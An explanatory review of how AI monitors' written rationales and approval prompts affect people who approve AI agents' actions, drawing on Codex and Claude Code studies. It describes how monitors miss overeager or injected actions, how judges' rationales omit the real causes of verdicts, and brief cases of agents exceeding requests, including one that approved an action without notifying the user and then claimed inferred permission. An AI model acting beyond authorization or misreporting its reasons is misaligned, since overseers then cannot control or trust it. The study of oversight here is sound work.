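# How an automated monitor's stated reasoning affects people who approve AI agents' actions

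## How people and monitors share the approval of agent actions

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Because some of these actions cause irreversible damage, many agents stop and ask a person for permission before taking a risky step. This request is the approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. In a growing number of products, a second AI system, the monitor, assesses the action first. It gives a verdict, such as "safe", "unsafe" or a level of risk, and may also give a written reason for that verdict, called the rationale.

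A monitor's rationale might help approvers tell safe actions from unsafe ones, but it might also lead them to agree without checking. Few experiments have tested this on people who approve agents' actions, so much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as security warnings, clinical alerts and other work in which people make judgments with AI advice.

### One action, from proposal to execution

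Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a small example from the company's own work with Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor denied that action, and the software asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes how Claude Code reviews an agent's actions. The agent first proposes an exact action, such as a command that names a file and a destination. Claude Code then checks the action against the current allow, ask and deny rules, which settle some cases immediately. Reading a file, or editing one in the working folder, generally needs no further review. Most other actions go to the monitor, a separate model that Anthropic calls a classifier. If the monitor allows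 the action, it runs, and the person usually sees no prompt. If the monitor blocks it, the agent receives a reason and may look for a safer approach, while the person gets a notice and can approve a retry.

When Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it passes on the user's messages and most of the agent's commands but removes the results of those commands, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot steer the monitor directly. The monitor can therefore lack a fact that the person can see. For example, Anthropic notes in its configuration guide that when a command checks whether a repository is public, the answer does not reach the classifier.

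### What a prompt can contain

Suppose the question about the report reaches an approver who has been busy with something else, and the prompt shows only the file and the address where the agent wants to publish it. An approver who recognises the address as a public site will probably deny the request, but one who takes it for a company server may well allow it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 31.8% reported checking the file that a request names, and 25.2% reported focusing on the command or the title. In this case the file name would look ordinary, because the danger lies in the destination.

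The prompt could add evidence, meaning facts that the approver can inspect, such as the site's visibility setting, the log entry for the failed internal upload, or a line in the report that marks it as confidential. Evidence gives the approver something to judge, but checking it takes time and effort, which matters a good deal to a person with forty other prompts to get through.

By contrast, a bare verdict such as "Unsafe" contains no information about the report or the site, so it can change the decision only as far as the approver trusts the monitor. A rationale falls between the two. "The file contains internal figures and the destination is public" makes two claims, and the approver knows where to check them. Until someone does, the approver is still relying on the monitor for both, even if the sentence reads like a statement of fact.

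The rationale can also be sensible and still support the wrong decision. The team may have written the report for publication without telling the agent so. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some security decisions depend on context missing from the user's instructions, which no model can supply, however capable. An approver who knows about the publication plan should overrule the monitor.

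### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by allowing an unsafe action or denying a harmless one. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe proposals that approvers allow, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals that they allow. A useful prompt lowers the unsafe approval rate while keeping the legitimate approval rate high. Either rate is easy to perfect alone. For example, an approver can bring the unsafe approval rate to zero by denying everything, but then the agent can't do any work.

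*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports data from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs, 35.2% of players caught every threat. 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands, so about two in five of the players who caught every threat did it partly by refusing legitimate work. Another 7% approved every prompt. These proportions should not be applied to a workplace, because the players knew the game was a test and roughly 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

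Threats are far rarer in ordinary work, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. If 10 proposals in 1,000 are unsafe, an approver who allows all of them is right 99% of the time but stops none of the unsafe ones. Similarly, if a rationale leads people to deny more unsafe actions and more harmless ones in equal proportion, it has made them stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

### How approvers come to lean on a monitor

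Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of finding and weighing information oneself. In an error of omission, the approver misses what the aid missed. For example, the monitor raises no concern about the public site, so the approver never looks at the address. In an error of commission, the approver follows the aid's wrong advice. For example, the monitor recommends publishing the report, and the approver agrees even though the screen shows a public address. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that European law already recognises the problem, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias.

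Over-reliance means following the monitor when it is wrong and the approver would have done better alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the monitor when it is right. For example, an approver who has seen the monitor flag a dozen harmless uploads may approve a harmful one despite its warning.

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement, even when the first answer is poor. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring on AI systems as people being more willing to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own. The order of information in an approval prompt therefore matters, because an approver sees a verdict at the top before seeing the command.

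Habituation means that people pay less attention to a message as it recurs. Approval fatigue means that they scrutinize actions less as approval prompts accumulate, and Anthropic gives it as a reason for automated review in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Both can begin before a monitor is involved, so an approver may have already stopped reading by the time the monitor's rationale appears.

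### What current products show

Many agent systems still ask a person to approve actions. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had users approve or reject individual operations while the agent worked. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts that put the whole burden on the user or review by a model that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission policy covered, but Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or deny actions in its agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser.

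The prompts are mostly sparse, and the barest just identify what the agent wants to reach. For example, when an agent asks to fetch a web page, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, displays the site. For other tools, it displays the tool's name and inputs, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* urges users to review carefully before approving. Claude Code's manual prompt for a shell command is a little fuller. In Anthropic's example, it shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the line "This command requires approval" and a list of possible answers. The description gives the command's purpose but doesn't assess its risk, and in manual mode no monitor has assessed it either.

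A contributor to the forum of Cursor, another programming tool, proposed an extra option in *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. It would explain each part of a command to the approver, relate the command to the agent's current task and highlight risky patterns such as a recursive deletion. The manual prompts that Anthropic and Microsoft document include none of these features.

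When a monitor gives a reason, the product often sends it to the agent. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, users can hand approvals to a separate reviewer model. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact transcript and the exact request, decides, and returns a rationale. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the agent with an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. If the agent asks, any account of the reviewer's objection may reach the user second-hand, from the agent whose action was refused. The user can also approve a single retry from a list of recent denials, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

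When Claude Code blocks an action, the person typically sees a notice such as "bash denied by auto mode", followed by a tag such as [Data Exfiltration] that names the rule the monitor matched. In most sessions the agent also receives only the name of a rule, with no written explanation. To see the blocked command, the person has to open a separate tab or find it in the conversation. Under VS Code's Assisted permissions setting, a language model judges each action, and the person must confirm any that it does not approve. Microsoft's documentation does not mention a written reason in that confirmation. Showing a full rationale beside the command to the person deciding is therefore less common in these products than the spread of monitors might suggest, and the case for adding one rests largely on the expectation that it would help.

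### Which cases reach the approver, and what a reason might do

Automated review is replacing routine approval prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, with the monitor switched on. VS Code's own default is still manual, and Michael and Roesner found Codex's reviewer off by default. In April, Wang and colleagues found no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's stated intention, but Claude Code's classifier now blocks actions that go beyond what the user requested.

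With such a monitor running, the approver mainly sees actions that the monitor has blocked or declined to approve, rather than a long stream of mostly routine commands. Each action comes with an unfavourable verdict, so the approver is deciding whether to overrule the monitor. Many of these actions may be harmless. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the person for approval. The approver is never asked about actions that the monitor wrongly passed, so the monitor's rationale cannot help the approver catch them.

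Sometimes the person does not know that a monitor has stepped in. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the system itself approved the creation of an email draft without notifying them. When they asked about it, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request.

When a case does reach a person, there are two rival expectations about how a written reason will affect their decision. One is that it will inform them. The Cursor contributor wanted explanations in order to verify a command before it ran, and the reason "the destination is public" leaves an approver only one thing to check about the upload. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners reported using another tool or agent to review an agent's work, which suggests an interest in second opinions. If this expectation holds, approvers who read a rationale should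 stop more unsafe actions, let more harmless ones through, and notice when the monitor's reason does not fit the facts.

The other expectation is that a stated reason makes approvers more likely to agree with the monitor's verdict, whether or not the reason is sound. A fluent explanation can give the impression that someone has already done the checking. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a model can generate a convincing explanation that is wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

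Both accounts predict better decisions when the monitor is right, so a study that uses only correct verdicts cannot distinguish between them. When the monitor is wrong, an informed approver should catch the mistake, while a persuaded one should repeat it with more confidence. Deference could still reduce errors overall if the monitor's verdicts are better than the approver's, as they were in Anthropic's own comparison of its classifier with human testers. But an approver who always defers only adds delay, and doesn't help in the case where the team meant to publish the report all along.

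## What a monitor's rationale contains and whether it reflects the verdict

How a monitor produces its rationale partly determines whether the rationale informs approvers or merely persuades them. Auto-review, the reviewer that can take over approvals in OpenAI's Codex, is easy to follow from start to finish because OpenAI has published its documentation, test results and code.

### From request to rationale in Codex

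Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in certain folders and run commands but by default cannot reach the internet. Auto-review runs only when the agent requests permission to go outside the sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere or open a blocked network connection. An agent would usually need permission to publish a report on a public site.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. In April it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). It reads the exact request and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI notes that it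 rarely does, so most verdicts are based on the transcript alone.

An early version of the code from March, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, shows how Codex shortens that transcript. It keeps the user's messages, because they show what the user authorized, and then adds up to 40 of the most recent other entries within a fixed budget. An older command result can therefore be left out, which prevents the reviewer from citing it.

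The reviewer applies a written policy, which companies and users can adapt. It targets actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a third-party guide, describes four levels of risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. High-risk actions need sufficient authorization from the user, a condition OpenAI (2026) also mentions in an account of how its staff use Codex. The verdict therefore depends on both how dangerous the action is and how clearly the user asked for it. An approver who reads only about the danger may not realise that the main doubt was about authorization.

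In the March version, the reviewer had to give a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence, in that order. Codex approved any action with a score below 80. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), another third-party guide, reports that by April Codex's notice about each review had four fields: a status, a risk level, an estimate of the user's authorization and a free-text rationale. The notice had no separate field for evidence.

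That guide illustrates the format with a denied command that would add an account named "codex" to a computer's administrators group. The sample rationale is that the command attempts to modify /etc/passwd, the file that lists user accounts. The denial is sensible, but adding an account to a group changes a different file. Although this is only a sample, a real monitor could make the same kind of mistake. An approver who looked up the detail would then find that the stated reason was false even though the verdict was sound.

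In March, Codex showed the verdict, score and rationale as a warning in the session for both approvals and denials. After a denial, the agent received a standard rejection message, to which OpenAI later added the rationale. The rationale did not always come from an assessment. If a review took longer than 90 seconds, the March version denied the action with a risk score of 100 and a stock sentence about the timeout. Codex now reports timeouts separately, and the agent gets a message that a timeout alone does not show that an action is unsafe.

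### What the published figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The ratios depend on the task and the settings, but at these rates a person would rarely see the reviewer's objections.

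Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, such as by transferring data or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page redirect the agent. When the researchers included further categories, such as destructive deletions, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to deny.

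The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This measures convenience more than accuracy, because users may approve requests they don't fully understand, which Trębacz and colleagues themselves list among the problems of manual review. All of these figures are about verdicts, and OpenAI has published no comparable figure for how often the rationale is true or how often it gives the real reasons for the verdict.

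### Reasoning towards a verdict and justifying one

A rationale is faithful if it states what produced the verdict, even if its claims are false. Suppose a monitor blocks the upload of the report and writes, "The file contains internal figures and the destination is public." Both claims may be true, but if the monitor would have allowed the upload had an earlier attempt not failed, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits that failure. If the monitor instead blocks the upload because it has mistaken a company server for a public site, its claim that the destination is public is false but faithful.

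A monitor can produce the same rationale in two ways. It may base its verdict on the file and the destination and then report that reasoning, or it may reach the verdict "unsafe" first and then write a rationale that fits. Language models are trained on a lot of well-argued prose and can write either kind fluently, so an approver can't tell them apart by reading.

Each part of a language model's output can depend only on what came before it, so a rationale written after a verdict cannot have influenced that verdict. The March version of Codex's reviewer gave its risk score before its rationale. However, a model such as GPT-5.4 Thinking can reason privately before it starts its answer, and the rationale might be a fair summary of that reasoning. The published format therefore doesn't show whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its score.

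A model's verdict also does not necessarily depend on the reasoning it writes first. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) studied small models that classify prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Training a 1.24-billion-parameter model to reason before its verdict did not improve accuracy. It scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. When Na had a reasoning model write its reasoning afresh several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. That is weak evidence on its own, because sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict each time. Na's other measurement is stronger evidence. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state gave "harmful" a confidence of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, which suggests that the model had settled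 on its answer before it wrote out the argument.

These models were much smaller than the one in Codex, and their task was simpler. Na expects written reasoning to matter more when a decision takes several steps, and weighing an action's risk against the user's authorization may be such a decision. Still, the result suggests that a stated reason may not be the cause of a verdict, even when it appears first.

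Developers of monitors disagree about what a written reason is for. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues for judging a monitor by whether its verdict is right, whether its rationale applies the safety policy correctly, and whether the verdict follows from that rationale. The monitor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) decides without writing anything down and produces a written account only on request. A human annotator checked 100 examples and found that these accounts mostly preserved the meaning of the reasoning that a separate "teacher" model had written for the same cases, and generally agreed with the monitor's own verdict. An account can match both the teacher's reasoning and the monitor's verdict without describing how the monitor decided.

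### Changing a cue and counting the verdicts

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful, without examining the model's internals, by changing only one detail that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the detail influenced the verdict, and a faithful rationale would have to mention it. The clearest experiments of this kind use AI judges, which are language models that compare two texts, pick the better one and give a reason.

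In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text an invented label, either a source (human, expert, language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025), and then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, so at least 30 of its verdicts depended on an invented date. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points in the same test, and by 22 points on the stories when the labels "human" and "language model" were swapped. Neither model's rationales mentioned the labels. They referred instead to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

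In a later, larger experiment, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of the results are below. The shift is the change in how often a judge chose the first text after the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts | Rationales that mention the label |
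|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 points | 25% |

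Across all judges and labels, verdicts shifted by an average of about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, while rationales mentioned the label 10% and 2% of the time, respectively. Those percentages make the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because they include labels that hardly moved any verdicts, such as gender, and pairs in which the label made no difference and needed no mention. Results for individual judges and labels are more informative, such as those for Claude 3 Haiku, where the date decided most verdicts on stories but the rationales never mentioned the date.

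Besides omitting factors that had a large effect, a rationale can mention factors that had little effect, as the two ethnicity rows show. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 often mentioned the writer's supposed ethnicity, but swapping the label barely changed their choices overall.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a monitor in an approval system. The judges were older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024). They chose between two texts on loose criteria, where a small influence can change a close decision, whereas a monitor applies a written policy to a single action. The judges mentioned the labels more often on factual questions than on stories, which gives some reason to hope that a stricter task produces more candid rationales, although the shifts on factual questions were still large. Until someone runs the same test on monitors of agent actions, an approver has no good reason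 to assume that a factor missing from the rationale didn't affect the verdict.

Requiring a judge to write notes before scoring can make it less dependent on such labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries that differed only in wording, with false labels for the kind of system that had written them, and then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it after the reveal in 76% to 85% of cases. When judges first had to write notes quoting the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes alone without editing them, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Part of this drop might come from judges calling more ties, but a third procedure also produced many ties and still had revision rates of 76% to 82%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but the difference is large and appears in all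 five models.

A monitor also reads material from the agent it is assessing, so its rationale may repeat the agent's framing. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation comes with them. Codex's instructions to the reviewer partly guard against this by describing the whole transcript as untrusted evidence. Even so, an approver should be slow to count similar explanations from the agent and the monitor as two independent opinions.

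### Whether an unfaithful rationale can still help

When approvers check the claims in a rationale, they need facts about the action and have little use for an accurate account of how the monitor reached its verdict. For example, an approver who reads that the destination is public can check the site's settings, and the result is useful whatever triggered the verdict. Human colleagues also give useful warnings for reasons they can't fully reconstruct.

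Rationales can mislead people who read them to learn about the monitor. The guide to Codex's audit trails recommends storing rationales because they capture why the reviewer permitted or blocked an action, which investigators need to know after an incident. The cue experiments give reason to doubt that rationales capture this. An investigator who read GPT-4o's rationales would have concluded that it based its judgments on clarity, and would have missed the influence of the dates. An approver trying to learn when to trust the monitor has the same problem.

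Even for an approver who cares only about the action, a true reason may be incomplete. This matters little when she is inclined to deny the action, because one good reason is enough to stop it. To allow the action, she needs to know that nothing else is wrong with it. Suppose a monitor blocks an agent from publishing the report and mentions only the internal figures. The approver knows that the team has cleared those figures for publication, so she overrules the monitor, and the agent publishes the report, which also contains a customer's password.

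Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often explanations fall short in this way. Twenty language models explained denials under seven sets of rules, some for access to computer systems and some for public benefits. Because the rules were exact, a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could ever reverse the denial. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing for two separate reasons: it had too much in assets, and it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true and cited the correct regulation, but if the family had reduced its assets, it would still have been denied because it owned a home.

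Among 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have left the applicant ineligible. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for finding these cases. The strongest models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better. They gave workable explanations for 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons, but their average fell to 84% when four or more reasons applied. The experiment involved no human readers, and the models were explaining decisions made by a rule system, so it measures completeness but does not directly measure faithfulness. Completeness may well matter more than faithfulness to an approver who is thinking of overruling a monitor.

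It is also easier to improve. When Arunkumar added one sentence asking for every rule that caused the denial, the share of workable explanations rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also grew longer. Those from the smaller models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and included more irrelevant facts. An approver would have to read and check them all.

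## Repeated permission prompts and approval without reading

Even a faithful and complete rationale has no effect if the approver clicks "allow" without reading it. Reading takes attention every time and rarely changes her decision. If one prompt in 500 concerns an unsafe action, and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, the approver spends about 83 minutes reading for each unsafe action she encounters.

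An agent's task stops while someone reads a permission request. In 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another developer had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". In their survey, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

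Giving tired people more text to read may not help. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's own written reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A monitor's rationale is usually much shorter, so more people might read it, but they decide whether to read it before they know what it contains. Practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%), and they presumably recognise these at a glance. People are therefore most likely to skip the rationale for a routine-looking command, where a warning could add the most.

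### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment on this problem comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 when it made its monitor, the auto mode classifier, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

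Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The other 110 got past both. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but people answering prompts this way would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier.

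Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue that built up during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the start.

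The setting may have contributed. These were not the testers' own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People protecting their own files might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated should, if anything, be more careful.

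Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

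Dangerous commands were rare in the experiment, and nobody had told the testers to look for them. Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven, while players of Wauters's browser game, where threats were frequent and players were looking for them, missed about one in three. The gap fits the idea that people look harder when they expect to find something, but it does not measure the effect of rarity, because the two groups saw different commands under different pressures. Players' miss rates in the game fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, perhaps because players were tired or rushing to beat the clock.

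Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear whether the 143 who refused recognised the danger or whether some of them were just quick to refuse anything unfamiliar. In separate tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, so its high catch rate does not come from blocking everything.

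Anthropic reports no condition in which testers saw the classifier's verdict or its reason, so the 13.6% figure describes people who saw only the command. Seeing a reason might have changed many answers, since the classifier objected to 800 of the commands that testers approved. But a tester who simply followed the classifier's verdict would have reached 89% without understanding anything. To show that the reason itself informs people, an experiment would need to compare a group that sees only the verdict with one that also sees the reason, and include cases in which the classifier is wrong.

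In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who was paying attention could correct this kind of error, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic warned at the time that the classifier did not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review those changes themselves.

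The day after the results came out, the developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that fatigue makes constant approval unsafe. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Independent replication of the results on dangerous commands would also help, because Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it was about to replace.

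### Rejected commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. The rise since March isn't good evidence of growing carelessness either, because agents may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the more cautious users may have changed their settings.

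Anthropic's better evidence comes from comparing individual permission requests with plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger task, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same people, using the same product, evidently do object to some things it proposes.

Habituation could produce this difference, since commands come up far more often than plans. But a plan also gives the user more to object to. She may dislike the approach, the order of the steps or the amount of work, and a rejection may just be her way of asking for a revision. Rejecting a plan also disrupts less, because the work has not begun, whereas refusing a command interrupts work under way. She can also judge a plan in ordinary language, but she may learn very little from a command, however carefully she reads it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues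 (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A plain-language rationale could help a great deal if the main problem is that commands are hard to understand, because it would make the command as readable as the plan. But if the main problem is habituation, users would skip the rationale along with the command. The approval figures don't show which problem is the main one. An experimenter could test this by planting the same unsafe step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, and varying how clearly each describes the step.

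Many users have gone further and turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

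From February 2024 to March 2026, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. A better-written reason could have helped only where a prompt still appeared. People mostly post about things that went wrong, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

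### Fewer prompts without more scrutiny

If repetition tires people, a monitor that handles the routine cases should leave them with more attention for the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a small test of this idea. In August, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, mostly related to a trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

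One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model reviewed the actions first. It let 8 run automatically and left 10 for the person to decide, including all 7 that were out of scope. Both groups saw the same neutral descriptions. The model gave no reasons or recommendations, so its only contribution was to choose which actions people saw.

The filtered group approved slightly more of the out-of-scope actions.

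| Out-of-scope action | Approved when people reviewed every action | Approved when a model filtered the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% |
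| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) |

The difference of about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Yan gives no confidence interval, but if all 546 decisions were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 3 points fewer approvals to 14 points more. The true interval is probably wider because each person made seven of the decisions. The study therefore provides no good evidence that filtering made people more careless. It also gives no sign that filtering made them more careful, even though 7 of the 10 prompts they saw were out of scope, compared with 7 of 18 in the other group.

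People in the filtered group were still paying attention. Yan's completion figures imply that they allowed about 89% of the three required actions that reached them, so they did distinguish between the two kinds of action. They also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for those who reviewed everything. Part of that difference is because the easy cases had been filtered out, but the extra time still did not lead to more refusals.

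A shorter queue might not restore scrutiny because people may trust the filter. Yan told this group that the assistant would handle actions it judged to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. A participant could take a prompt as a sign of trouble, but could also assume that the system had already stopped anything really bad. More attention also may not have helped. Someone who hasn't noticed that nobody asked for a lounge pass will approve it however long she looks at the price. A sentence such as "You did not ask for this purchase" might help her more than a shorter queue, but Yan did not test one.

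The experiment was also too short to show much about fatigue, because people who reviewed every action spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions. The filter might be much more useful to a developer who answers prompts all day. No real money or data was at stake. An out-of-scope action is also not necessarily unsafe. Many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight, which probably explains why more than 80% of each group allowed it.

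A third group of 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that came up as prompts. This rate is not directly comparable with the others because participants saw only the actions their own rules had sent to them. Still, their choices show that a stated preference can be weak once a prompt appears. In 56 cases, a participant who had said before the session that the assistant should never take such an action on its own later met it as a prompt. They approved 24 of these actions. Yan could not tell whether being asked first had removed their objection, they had reconsidered, or they had stopped caring.

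### Habituation to dialogs and browser warnings

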